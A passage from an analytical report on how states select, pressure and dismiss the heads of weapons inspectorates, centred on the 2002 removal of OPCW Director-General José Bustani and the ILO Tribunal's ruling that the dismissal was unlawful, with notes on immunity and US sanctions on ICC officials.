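| Who can block | Any permanent member, or any seven of the Council's 15 members | Twelve of 35 governors, if all vote | Fourteen of 41 Council members, if it comes to a vote |
| Who tends to survive | Someone all five permanent members can tolerate | The favourite of a large majority, even if the rest object strongly | Someone whom most members rank high and few reject |
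| What a deadlock did to the post | Left a new inspectorate without a head | In 2009 nothing, because the old head was still in office | In 2002 left the deputy in charge |

Different voting rules would have changed these results. With a veto, Russia alone could have ended Amano's candidacy. Under the OPCW Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, his 23 votes out of 35 would have been one short. Ekéus had three declared opponents on the 15-member Security Council, too few to block him under either two-thirds rule.

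The veto is the worst rule for keeping the post filled, because a state that wants to protect a country from inspection may be content with a vacancy. In January 2000 the Council agreed on a chairman within ten days of Annan's first nomination, but the resolution did not provide for an acting chairman if it had failed to agree. (The same rule governs the choice of the UN Secretary-General, for which Grossi had only seven "encourage" votes out of 15 in the first poll of July 2026, according to The National (2026).) At the IAEA and the OPCW, an early start matters more than the voting rule. The IAEA Board began balloting in March 2009, eight months before ElBaradei's term ended, so it could fail once without leaving the post vacant.

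A drawback of consensus is that much of the decisive bargaining takes place between capitals, out of public view. In 2009, all six of Freeman's first-choice votes seem to have gone to Üzümcü in the next poll, and the American delegation believed that Freeman's supporters had been asked to switch. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, Üzümcü's backers offered in return. A recorded vote at least shows how large the opposition was.

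### Does the winner have to suit every great power?

Diplomats sometimes assume that the winner of such a contest is the candidate no great power objects to. Blix fits this best, since he got the job only after three permanent members had rejected someone else. Dallafior also appears to fit, because the United States and China were on the Council that recommended her and Russia let the appointment go through. Üzümcü fits too, since every Council member ranked him among its top three.

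Amano's election does not fit the claim. If the American diplomats were right about the ballots, Russia voted against him five times in one day and he still won. A great power without a veto needs a blocking third of the votes, as any other state does. Freeman's defeat also fits the claim poorly. He was a permanent member's candidate and came second or third, although, as far as the American cable shows, no other great power was campaigning against him.

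The claim holds where there is a veto and elsewhere roughly describes what consensus produces. Even there, a candidate whom nobody minds need not be weak. On her appointment, Dallafior said that investigating all credible allegations of chemical weapons use and denouncing confirmed cases was "non-negotiable" (Kimball (2026), in *OPCW Names New Director-General*), although Ukraine and its allies were accusing Russia of using such weapons. Governments can also misjudge the person they approve. The US government welcomed Blix in 2000, and within three years American critics were attacking his inspectors.

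### Deputies and other senior posts

Powerful states also influence appointments below the top job. Novosad and Werker (2019), in *Who Runs the International System?*, traced the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states were the most over-represented. Economic and military power, democracy and investment in diplomacy all predicted how many senior posts a country held. American influence declined over the period, but the Secretariat remained more pro-American than the world at large. These are correlations, and the Secretariat is not an inspectorate, but the inspectorate heads Ekéus and Blix also came from a Nordic state, Sweden. Small states have their own interest in winning such posts. The Swiss foreign ministry treats doing so as a strategic objective that helps to safeguard Swiss interests, according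 to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*.

The Vienna cables show how states and the director general bargain over deputy posts. A week after his selection, Amano told the US Mission that Russia insisted on keeping the post of deputy for nuclear energy. He advised the Americans to keep the post of deputy for management, because they could "never" expect to get it back if they gave it up. He also offered them a senior post in nuclear security. He wanted a "reliable person from a reliable country" for nuclear safety, and he needed at least one deputy from a developing country. He wanted to delay any proposal for term limits on his own office because he feared that the developing countries would demand deputy posts in exchange.

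Some of this is ordinary balancing in an organisation with members from every region. It becomes a problem for findings when the post a state treats as its own controls inspections, evidence or the staff who handle them. The deputy for safeguards was the closest to the reports on Iran of those Amano discussed, and he planned to keep the incumbent, Olli Heinonen, for at least a year. The head of management, a post he urged Washington to keep, had no direct say over findings, but he considered that post far more influential across the agency than the safety post. A deputy can also end up in charge without going through any of the contests described here, as Gee did at the OPCW for three months in 2002.

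## The removal of José Bustani in 2002

The OPCW's members dismissed its head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, on 22 April 2002, a month after the United States lost a no-confidence vote against him in the Executive Council. American officials said they wanted to save the OPCW from bad management. Bustani said the United States wanted a more obedient head and wanted to keep OPCW inspectors out of Iraq. He also said that no international organisation had previously dismissed its head in mid-term.

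### From re-election to dismissal

The members re-elected Bustani by acclamation in May 2000, a year early, for a second term ending in 2005. OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) reproduces his letters from the dispute. In one, he reminded Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, that the early re-election had been an American initiative. Powell had written to him in February 2001 that the organisation's accomplishments were "very impressive". In May 2001 the American delegate publicly thanked him for his "tireless work".

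The main contributors were less happy than these compliments suggest. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, the British ambassador and other large contributors visited Bustani on 23 February 2001 to object to his deep cuts in inspections. In April, British and other diplomats pressed him on financial controls and asked him to revise his budget request for 2002. Bustani later wrote that no large contributor except the United States had told him of any concern about their relationship, which is hard to reconcile with those visits.

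In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall Bustani. Brazil refused, and de Araujo later explained to the Conference in *Statement by Brazil* that Bustani was on leave from the foreign service and answered to the OPCW's whole membership. On 18 February an American diplomat told two members of Bustani's office that he had 30 days to leave if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. Ten days later the United States asked him directly to resign, and in early March it sent other governments a paper with about 30 complaints. Britain told him on 15 March that he should step down.

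John Bolton, the under secretary of state who ran the campaign, went to The Hague on the eve of the Council's March session to ask Bustani in person to resign. Bob Rigg, a former aide to Bustani, told the Associated Press in 2005 that when Bustani refused, Bolton said "Now we'll do it the other way" and walked out (Sun Journal). Bolton recalled offering "a gracious and dignified exit" (Star-Advertiser, *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*).

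The Council rejected the no-confidence motion on 22 March. Unlike the Council, the Conference had the power to dismiss Bustani, and the United States asked for a special session of the Conference the same day (OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session* (2002)). A third of the members had to agree to the session, and a third had by 9 April (OPCW (2002)). Bustani complained that the United States had sought their agreement without sending them the explanatory memoranda that should have accompanied its request.

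The session opened on Sunday 21 April. The OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), which 24 other states sponsored along with the United States, gave a single reason for dismissal, "the lack of confidence in the present Director-General". It did not allege misconduct. The Conference voted by roll call the next day and ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect. A group of three ambassadors put the cost of terminating his contract at €217,335.12. (The ILO Administrative Tribunal held in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful.)

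### Two votes and two ways of counting

In the Council, 17 members supported the motion of no confidence, five opposed it, 18 abstained and one was absent. The motion needed 28 votes, so it fell 11 short. In the Conference, 48 states voted for dismissal, seven voted against and 43 abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Abstentions do not count there, so dismissal needed only 37 of the 55 votes cast. The 48 votes in favour were 87 per cent of those cast and came from a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

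| Counting rule | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council, 22 March** | | | |
| Two-thirds of all 41 members (the actual rule) | 28 | 17 | Fails by 11 |
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes | 15 | 17 | Passes |
| **Conference, 22 April** | | | |
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes (the actual rule) | 37 | 48 | Passes |
| Majority of the 98 states that voted or abstained | 50 | 48 | Fails by 2 |
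| Two-thirds of those 98 states | 66 | 48 | Fails by 18 |
| Majority of all 145 members | 73 | 48 | Fails by 25 |
| Two-thirds of all 145 members | 97 | 48 | Fails by 49 |

Bustani would have lost the March vote under the Conference's voting rule, and would have comfortably survived the April vote under the Council's. The United States did not need to change many states' positions between the two votes because it had moved the question to a body with a different voting rule.

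Early accounts got both results wrong. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) gave the Conference vote as 48 to 6, omitting Belarus's vote against, and reported that the Council had "carried" the motion of no confidence. The journal's next issue corrected the Conference count to 48 to 7. The State Department also treated the Council's March vote as a defeat for Bustani. In a sense it was, since more than three times as many members had voted against him as for him.

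On 2 April Bustani wrote to foreign ministers that in the Conference an abstention would count "as a vote against me", and Brazil's delegate repeated the warning at the session. Formally, an abstention counted for neither side. But under the two-thirds rule it took two yes votes to offset each no vote, so a state that abstained when it could have voted no gave up considerable influence. With 48 votes in favour, 25 against would have blocked the motion, so Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no.

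Some governments may have misunderstood the voting rule. A week after Bustani's letter, his special assistant told reporters that dismissal would need two-thirds of the whole membership, which would have made abstaining a safe way to protect him. Brazil had explained the actual rule to the delegates in the hall, but many were presumably voting on instructions from home.

Unpaid dues also affected who could vote. Of the 113 states that attended, the official report lists Gabon and Ukraine as absent from the vote and records nothing for another 13, including Moldova, which had sponsored the motion. The Associated Press counted 15 that had no voting rights because they were far behind with their dues. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had paid some countries' arrears in return for their support, but an American official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the story. Even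 if the allegation were true, it would not explain the result, because with only seven votes against, 14 in favour would have been enough.

### The American charges and Bustani's replies

In *US Statement*, Mahley made the American case to the Conference on 21 April, and some delegations reportedly booed. He accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, managing money badly afterwards and failing to give the Council clear figures during the resulting crisis. He also blamed Bustani for low staff morale, arbitrary personnel decisions and disdain for the Council, and summed up the problem as an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". He conceded that the financial trouble was not all Bustani's doing and declined to go into detail about particular incidents.

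His most specific accusation was that the United States had received a document on 5 April in which Bustani offered to appoint an American "freely chosen by the United States" as his deputy if Washington helped to make the special session unnecessary. If the offer was genuine, Bustani was prepared to trade a senior post for his own job while writing to foreign ministers about the independence of his office. Bustani told the Conference the next day that he had "absolutely no knowledge of any such document" and that the secretariat had never prepared one (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002)). Neither man said who had delivered the document.

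Bustani had already answered the other charges in a 61-point paper. He blamed the deficit of 2000 on a member state that had not destroyed its chemical weapons on schedule, which meant the OPCW could not carry out the planned inspections and bill the state for them. He wrote that late payments in 2001 had kept the organisation from spending €3.6 million it was owed. The auditors had never reported mismanagement, and every chief financial and administrative officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington.

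In October 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published an outside check on the financial charge. The GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) found that the OPCW had overestimated its income every year, partly by counting on dues from countries that had not paid for years. The OPCW's auditor and its financial advisory body had asked for more realistic budgets since 1998 but had not received them. The advisory body had also concluded that the secretariat knew about the shortfall in 2000 and should have managed the budget more carefully. The OPCW ended 2000 with a deficit of $2.8 million, and in 2001 it carried out only 200 of 293 planned inspections.

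The charge of poor budgeting was well founded, but the same audit found that the United States, which made the charge, had contributed to the shortage. States with chemical weapons have to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting them, and in June 2002 they owed more than $2 million, of which the United States owed $1.4 million. The United States and Russia had often paid such bills several years late.

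The charges about staff are harder to judge. Bustani admitted that morale was "sometimes low" but blamed uncertain funding and pressure from some governments to cut posts. He pointed out that only 6 per cent of fixed-term staff had left in 2001. Staff had won six of the ten cases the ILO tribunal decided, at a cost to the OPCW of $408,936, whereas his accusers spoke of millions. The GAO had planned a full review of the OPCW's management, which might have settled some of this. But when its auditors visited The Hague in May 2002, a month after the dismissal, the OPCW and the State Department limited their access to officials and documents, so they had to confine the review to the budget.

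Accused of threatening five states with punitive inspections, Bustani replied that he could not choose the sites himself. Every inspection plan needed four signatures, including his deputy's, and the only change to the 2001 plan had been to reduce the number of inspections in the United States.

American officials also had a complaint that Mahley left out of his speech. In March, he had told American employees of the OPCW that Bustani had promoted a Russian at the expense of his deputy, John Gee, knowing that Washington would not accept a Russian Director-General. Mills (2002) recorded the remark in *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, an informal note marked "not for attribution". An American official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove Gee was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Bustani maintained that Gee still supervised all nine divisions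 of the secretariat.

Trevor Findlay, the director of VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, called the American campaign against Bustani "ham fisted" but thought that the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired". Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, found no grounds for dismissal in the American list of complaints, such as corruption or defiance of the Conference. He traced about a quarter of the complaints to an inadequate budget. Bustani had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, possibly through the UN Secretary-General, but the United States had turned this down. Governments therefore had to choose between the two sides' assertions without an independent examination of the evidence on staff and finances.

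### Iraq

In 2013 Bustani gave his fullest account of why the United States wanted him removed. Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have obliged them to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. His staff were planning a visit to Iraq for late January 2002, and the news "caused an uproar in Washington". He believed that his inspectors would have found nothing, because Iraq's chemical weapons had been destroyed in the 1990s, and that this finding would have removed the justification for an invasion.

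Bolton dismissed the story, saying "He made that argument after we invaded". But on 29 March 2002, a year before the invasion, Reuters quoted a State Department official who ridiculed Bustani for claiming that "we are pursuing his ouster in aid of our plan to invade Iraq". The American paper of March 2002 also listed Bustani's efforts over Iraq among its complaints, accusing him of seeking an "inappropriate role" there and of trying to impose the OPCW and the Convention's limitations on a matter for the Security Council.

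The most valuable witness is Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who was Bolton's deputy at the time. She told the Associated Press that Bolton did not come up with the idea of removing Bustani, but "leaped on it enthusiastically" and ran the whole campaign. She said Bustani's initiative on Iraq was the "coup de grace" that settled the matter for Bolton. She had no obvious reason to help Bustani, and in 2013 she still said that Bolton was not alone in thinking Bustani had "stepped over some lines". Ralph Earle, another veteran of the arms-control bureau, stressed mismanagement and Bustani's "big ego". Both thought that recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job, but that he should have consulted Washington about Iraq.

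Other witnesses had less direct knowledge. Celso Lafer, Brazil's foreign minister at the time, said Powell had told him privately that people in the administration wanted Bustani out. Lafer concluded that they wanted to act without multilateral constraints. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, said many had believed the Americans wanted no outside meddling over Iraq, and that this "could be the case". Rigg thought Washington could not rely on the OPCW to reach the findings it wanted.

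The testimony suggests that officials were already unhappy with Bustani for other reasons and that Iraq led them to decide to remove him. It does not show that they acted to protect a plan for war. UNMOVIC had much stronger rights of access than the OPCW, and an American official could sincerely have worried that Iraq would use the weaker regime to avoid the stronger one. But keeping the matter in the Security Council also kept it where the United States had a veto, so that worry is difficult to separate from a wish to protect a plan for war. Bustani's claim that his inspectors would have "completely" nullified the case for invasion is doubtful, because Iraq had not yet joined the Convention and UNMOVIC's inspections a year later did not prevent the war.

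Bustani also suspected a motive related to the OPCW's routine work. He wrote in a Brazilian journal in 2002 that Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 "in a menacing tone" about decisions that belonged to the Director-General alone. He told *Le Monde* that Bolton had wanted him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and to hire certain Americans, and that he had refused. This is the only allegation of direct pressure on a finding in the affair. If true, it would be more serious than anything in the argument over Iraq, but it rests on Bustani's word. Bolton declined to comment for the Associated Press investigation that repeated it.

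### The threat to the budget and the abstentions

Mahley's speech to the Conference did not mention that the United States provided 22 per cent of the budget. But according to Mills's note, he had told the American staff on 18 March that if Bustani stayed, the United States would pay nothing more. It would withhold the second half of its dues for 2002, all its dues for 2003, its voluntary contributions and the money it owed for inspections. He said the United States was prepared to "bring the Organization down", because the treaty would remain binding without it. The note is one person's summary of a meeting, but diplomats later described the same threat and said the United States had warned that Japan and several other countries would also stop paying. The six largest contributors, including the United States and Japan, provided about 70 per cent of the budget, according to a British minister's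 answer in Hansard (2002).

Bustani told the Conference that the funding threat was smaller than it looked. The United States owed €12 million in dues for 2002 and had already paid half. "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" he asked (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002)). He said the gap could reach €12 million if like-minded countries also refused to pay, but this figure covered only one year. Mills thought the organisation could run out of money by May or June.

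The United States' threat to stop paying influenced governments that had no great quarrel with Bustani. Mills reported that on the morning of 18 March the European Union told Bustani he had to resign for the good of the organisation, given the "intransigence" of the United States. Britain said publicly that he had lost the confidence of many Council members and that the OPCW needed a head whom all its members could trust (Hansard, 2002). But a large contributor can cause such a loss of confidence just by threatening to stop paying, because the threat gives other governments a reason to want the head gone whatever they think of his work.

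All the European Union's members voted for dismissal except France, which abstained. India, Nigeria and the Philippines also voted in favour. No Latin American or Arab state did. Brazil, Mexico and Cuba voted against, and the other Latin American and Arab states that took part abstained. Russia, China, Iran and Belarus also voted against. Few of the 43 governments that abstained are on record explaining why. A yes vote would have endorsed dismissal on thin evidence, and a no vote would have defied the United States and perhaps lost the organisation a fifth or more of its budget. Abstaining avoided both, and under the Conference's voting rule it also let the motion pass.

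The day after the vote, Ambassador Donald A. Mahley told the Conference that the member states appoint the Director-General and that "he serves at their pleasure" (Mahley 2002, *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*). *Emerging From a Trial by Fire* (Tregonning 2002) reports that the United States paid the rest of its 2002 dues on 15 May and almost half of what it owed for inspections. Bustani had warned the delegates not to expect a flood of money if he left. He said the OPCW needed a budget increase of more than 20 per cent for 2003 and the main contributors would not accept more than 10. In October the members agreed on 9.9 per cent and left 33 posts vacant.

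## What the law protects and what it leaves open

When the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani in April 2002, the Chemical Weapons Convention committed each of them not to influence him in his work, but it did not mention dismissal. Bustani appealed to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in July 2003 that member states may not remove the head of an organisation whenever they like. He won compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for almost a year. The United States, which had pressed for his removal, was not a party to the case.

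### Three versions of the same promise

The independence rules of all three inspectorates are based on Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. Under that article, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or take instructions from governments, and governments agree not to try to influence them. The IAEA Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention repeat both rules with small changes. UNMOVIC had no clause of its own, because Resolution 1284 placed its staff directly under Article 100.

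| | UN Charter, Article 100 | IAEA Statute, Article VII | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head may not take instructions from | Any government or other authority outside the UN | Any source outside the Agency | Any government or other source outside the OPCW |
| The head answers to | The UN alone | The Board, which has "authority" and "control" over the head | The Conference and the Executive Council alone |
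| Member states promise | Not to seek to influence the head or staff | The same | The same |
| Removal in mid-term | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The clauses differ most on whom the head answers to, and the OPCW's version can support opposite conclusions about dismissal. It makes the Director-General responsible "only to the Conference and the Executive Council", so he does not have to obey Washington. But being responsible to the Conference might also mean that the Conference can dismiss him. Mahley took that view the day after the vote. In remarks that the Acronym Institute reprinted, he described a "hierarchical relationship" among the OPCW's three organs.

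None of the three texts penalizes a government for breaking its promise not to influence the head. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can bring another before the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The IAEA Statute is stronger here, since disputes about its meaning go to that court unless the parties settle them or choose another method. The promise also covers only influence on how the head discharges official duties, so a government that wants a different head can reply that it is not telling the present one how to do the job.

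### The idea behind the clauses

Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, defended Article 100 in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, while the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo crisis. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961) begins with a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but "no neutral men". Hammarskjöld thought that if this were right, governments would be back where they were in 1919, before they had any permanent international staff.

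The first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, taking turns to serve the League's Council. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a single staff that owed its loyalty to the League alone, and the League's regulations barred staff from taking instructions from governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter repeats those regulations almost word for word. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States proposed it at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and the other delegations accepted it unanimously. The behaviour of the German and Italian Fascists in the League years had shown that the rules needed to bind governments as well as officials.

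Soon afterwards, most UN members rejected a proposal to give each government a say over the appointment of its own nationals, because they feared it would let governments put indirect pressure on the Secretary-General. Candidates to head the OPCW or the IAEA cannot run without a government's nomination, so they have less protection on this point than a junior UN official was meant to have.

At a press conference two weeks after the lecture, Hammarskjöld conceded part of Khrushchev's point. He agreed that nobody worth anything is without convictions, but argued that a person of integrity can still carry out "neutral action". The League's secretariat had tried to remain impartial by staying out of political disputes. Hammarskjöld argued that the UN Charter ruled this out because it allows the Security Council and the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks. The head of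 an inspectorate is in much the same position. A finding that a state has used chemical weapons helps that state's enemies, however carefully the head words it, so people have to judge the head's neutrality by how the head reached the finding rather than by whom it pleased. This test is sound but hard for outsiders to apply, because much of the relevant conduct happens in private.

### How the Tribunal decided for Bustani

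Bustani filed his complaint on 19 July 2002. The OPCW had accepted the Tribunal's authority over its employment disputes in a July 1997 letter, when he was its Director-General. It argued that the letter did not cover him because he had not been a member of staff. The regulations place staff under the Director-General's authority, so it is hard to count the Director-General as one of them.

The judges disagreed, ruling that Bustani was an international civil servant with the same right as other staff to go to the Tribunal. As head of the secretariat, he had been its "foremost 'official'". The OPCW's agreement with its host country, the Netherlands, also listed the Director-General as an OPCW official. The judges accepted that this agreement could not give them jurisdiction, but said it showed how the OPCW itself used the word. Bustani had also received staff benefits, and Article VIII imposes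 the same ban on outside instructions on the head, the inspectors and everyone else in the secretariat.

In 1999 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, put a clause in its head's contract to give the Tribunal jurisdiction. The OPCW cited this clause to argue that a head whose contract had no such clause could not use the Tribunal. The judges replied that UNESCO had merely cleared up a possible difficulty, and that its clause did not prove that every other organisation had barred its head from the Tribunal.

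The OPCW's main defence was that the dismissal was a political act by its highest organ. It cited an earlier judgment in which the Tribunal had declined to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's top conference. The judges found that case irrelevant. They held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early "is an administrative decision, even if it is based on political considerations", because it affected one person's contract. If a political motive had been enough to prevent review, officials would have lost their protection when they most needed it.

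A procedural objection remained, because staff normally have to go to an internal Appeals Council before they can sue. Bustani would have had to appeal against the Conference to a body he had set up himself, then wait for his successor to make the final decision. Both sides agreed this was absurd, and the judges let him sue directly.

The judges rejected some of his arguments, holding that the special session had been properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers to examine problems in the secretariat. The OPCW also said that some members had already had doubts about him in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. The judges remarked that the vote had still been unanimous. They objected mainly to the decision itself, which cited only a lack of confidence and gave reasons they called "extremely vague".

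The judges had more than one view of the Convention's silence on dismissal to consider. The OPCW's Legal Adviser had told Bustani in March 2002 that the members could not remove him at all during his term. They had been free not to renew it in 2000, but had renewed it. Bustani circulated the opinion to the delegates in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) on the day the special session opened, so they had at least one legal warning before they voted, although it came from a subordinate of Bustani's. The United States held that the Director-General serves at the members' pleasure.

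The Tribunal held that a power to dismiss the head at will would be "an unacceptable violation of the principles" behind international organisations, because it would expose officials to pressure and political change. A fixed term protects a head's independence only if the members cannot cut it short when they choose. But the judges did not rule out dismissal for "grave misconduct", if the head could first present a defence to "an independent and impartial body". Bustani had been able to speak, but to the states that were about to vote on his dismissal rather than to an independent body.

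If a head runs an organisation badly but does not commit grave misconduct, the Tribunal's reasoning might mean that the members have to wait up to four years for the term to end. The OPCW had argued that a loss of confidence is an exceptional circumstance because it puts the whole organisation at risk, but the American threat to the budget had helped to create that risk. The judges did not define grave misconduct or say who should sit on the independent body.

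The judges found the dismissal unlawful on this ground and did not rule on Bustani's claim that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure. They did write that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, and Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, treats this as a finding of the court. But the judges never considered whether the United States had broken its promise not to influence the Director-General, and they had no authority over states in any case.

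### The remedy and its limits

The Tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani three sums:

- his salary and allowances from the dismissal to 12 May 2005, the end of his term, excluding his representation allowance and less anything already paid to him on his departure
- €50,000 in moral damages
- €5,000 in costs

He had asked for €1 million in moral damages and promised to give it to the OPCW's technical aid programme for developing countries. If he earned about as much as his successor, whose net base salary was between $127,000 and $142,813 a year, he lost roughly $390,000 to $440,000 in basic pay. The total bill was probably about 1 per cent of the dues OPCW members owed for one year.

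The OPCW had to pay out of money that comes from all its members. If they shared the cost in proportion to their dues, the United States bore less than a quarter of it, and the states that had voted to keep Bustani also paid. A fraction of such a sum is unlikely to deter a government that wants to remove an inspectorate head and has already threatened to stop funding the organisation that would have to pay.

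The judgment also could not undo the dismissal in practice. The Tribunal delivered it on 16 July 2003, 15 months after the vote. Under its statute, filing a complaint does not suspend the disputed decision, so the members were free to appoint Rogelio Pfirter while the case was pending. Bustani did not ask for his job back. If he had, the judges could still have awarded him money instead, as their statute allows when reversing a decision is impossible or inadvisable. They would have had a strong reason to do so, because reinstating him would have left two people with a legal claim to the same post.

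### Objections to the judgment

The judgment troubled some international lawyers. *Casenote*, a law journal commentary, observes that on one reading it took the law in a new direction, because a court for staff disputes purported to set aside a decision of an organisation's highest political organ. Governments had given the Conference final authority over the OPCW's affairs, and nothing in the Convention gives a three-judge court in Geneva authority over the Conference.

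The Tribunal's reasoning answers most of this. The judges reviewed the Conference's treatment of one employee and left its powers over policy alone. Because Bustani accepted compensation rather than reinstatement, Pfirter, whom the members had chosen, stayed in office. The OPCW had also agreed to let the Tribunal hear its employment disputes. The importance of the body that dismissed Bustani was not a good enough reason to exempt the most politically exposed job in the organisation.

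*Casenote* also raises the more awkward problem that the Tribunal's reasoning was inconsistent. The head of an organisation is an employee but also has a "constitutional" role as part of its structure, and the Tribunal treated Bustani as far as possible as an employee only. Yet its main reason for ruling that he could not be dismissed at will was that independence matters for "the proper functioning of international organisations" as well as for the officials themselves. That argument has little to do with ordinary employment law and depends on the head's public role, which the judges had largely ignored when they decided what kind of official he was.

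The Tribunal could have taken the constitutional role of an inspectorate's head more seriously and still decided in Bustani's favour. The head's main duty is to report facts about the states that vote on removal. Judges and public auditors are therefore a better comparison than a prime minister, and many countries allow their removal only for misconduct or incapacity. A critic could respond that people who hold constitutional offices often depend on the body that chose them, and that a parliament can bring down a government without proof of grave misconduct. But a parliament dismisses a prime minister over policy, which is a proper subject for a vote.

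### A contract without a removal clause

The OPCW's members had an early chance to write rules for removing a Director-General when they appointed Pfirter and adopted new conditions for the post on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) covers the salary, a representation allowance of €25,000 a year, the rent of an official residence and the usual staff benefits. It allows the Director-General to resign on six months' notice, but does not provide for removal by the members or name a tribunal. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (1997), which contains the instructions for the first Director-General's contract, also covers only pay and benefits.

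The omission is odd because the OPCW told the Tribunal in November 2002 that a head could sue only if an express clause allowed it. Its members had approved terms without such a clause four months earlier.

In November 2025 the Conference authorised its chairperson to sign a contract with Sabrina Dallafior, the next Director-General, still on the conditions of 25 July 2002, as adjusted since by the Executive Council (OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025)). The Council may adjust these conditions only to keep them in line with those of OPCW staff or the heads of UN organisations. Unless it has used this power to add a clause on dismissal, Dallafior would have to rely on the 2003 judgment if member states tried to dismiss her.

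That would be better than nothing. The Tribunal has already rejected the OPCW's argument that it cannot hear such a case, and the terms of 2002 still tie the head's benefits to those of the staff, which was one of the judges' reasons for treating Bustani as a staff member. But the gap also hurts the member states. If a Director-General took bribes, they would have no agreed procedure for a lawful dismissal and would have to create an impartial body in the middle of the scandal. States can agree on such rules in advance. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, sets out the grounds for removing a judge or prosecutor, the majorities required and the accused person's right to answer.

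An ordinary OPCW inspector has more formal protection from dismissal than the Director-General. Under the staff regulations, last revised in November 2018, the Director-General may end a staff member's contract early only on listed grounds, such as unsatisfactory work or a lack of integrity, and only after a special advisory board has reported on the case (OPCW, 2018). (Serious misconduct can lead to summary dismissal.) The staff member can then appeal to the Tribunal. Staff who come under pressure from a government must promptly tell the Director-General, but the regulations name no one for the Director-General to tell.

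A Director-General's own government could also put their post in doubt by leaving the treaty, because Article VIII, as reproduced on the legal site acts.co.za, allows only citizens of member states to serve as Director-General. That would be an extreme step, and no government is likely to take it just to remove someone.

The IAEA also accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction, so a dismissed Director General could use Bustani's arguments. The Board would probably reply that the Statute puts the Director General under its "control". That gives the Board a stronger claim to direct the Director General's work than the OPCW's Council has, but a right to direct does not obviously include a right to dismiss without cause. UNMOVIC was part of the UN, which had its own staff tribunal, so the Bustani judgment could only have served as an example there.

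The 2003 judgment protects a head only until the end of the term. Alongside Bustani's case, Stanič cites that of Robert Watson, an outspoken American climate scientist who lost the chair of the UN's climate panel three days before Bustani's dismissal. Watson's term had ended and the panel elected someone else, so he had no dismissal to challenge in court. A government that wants to replace the head of an inspectorate can likewise wait until the term ends and then seek a successor.

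### Immunity from courts

International officials also have immunity, which prevents a country's courts from trying them or hearing lawsuits against them over their official acts. According to Hammarskjöld, the delegates at San Francisco foresaw that an official's duties might bring him into conflict with his own country, and gave UN staff immunity so that governments could not use the law to punish them. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Director-General and the staff the immunity they need to do their work independently. Without immunity, a state that disliked a finding could charge the inspectors with spying or sue their head for defamation.

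The immunity belongs to the organisation. OPCW staff cannot use it to escape private debts or ignore the law, and the Director-General may waive it, after consulting the Executive Council where appropriate.

But governments can put pressure on officials without going to court, for example by keeping them out of the country. In April 2019 the United States revoked the visa of Fatou Bensouda, then the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, over her inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this for inspections by requiring each member to issue multiple-entry visas to the inspectors it has accepted. That duty does not cover the head's other travel, such as a trip to New York to brief the Security Council.

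Financial sanctions can do more damage. A government can impose them without charging anyone with a crime or proving anything at trial. Once it lists someone, banks and companies subject to its laws must stop dealing with that person. Because so many payments and online services pass through American firms, a US listing can disrupt the life of someone who lives in The Hague and has never kept money in the United States.

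### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Like an inspectorate, it depends on officials who reach unwelcome conclusions about powerful states. The United States never joined the court and objects to its claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis. The court maintains that it may try crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

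In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that authorised sanctions on the court's officials and barred those listed from entering the United States. Over the following months his administration sanctioned several judges because of an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and an earlier decision to open a case about American troops in Afghanistan, according to Psaledakis (2026) in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*.

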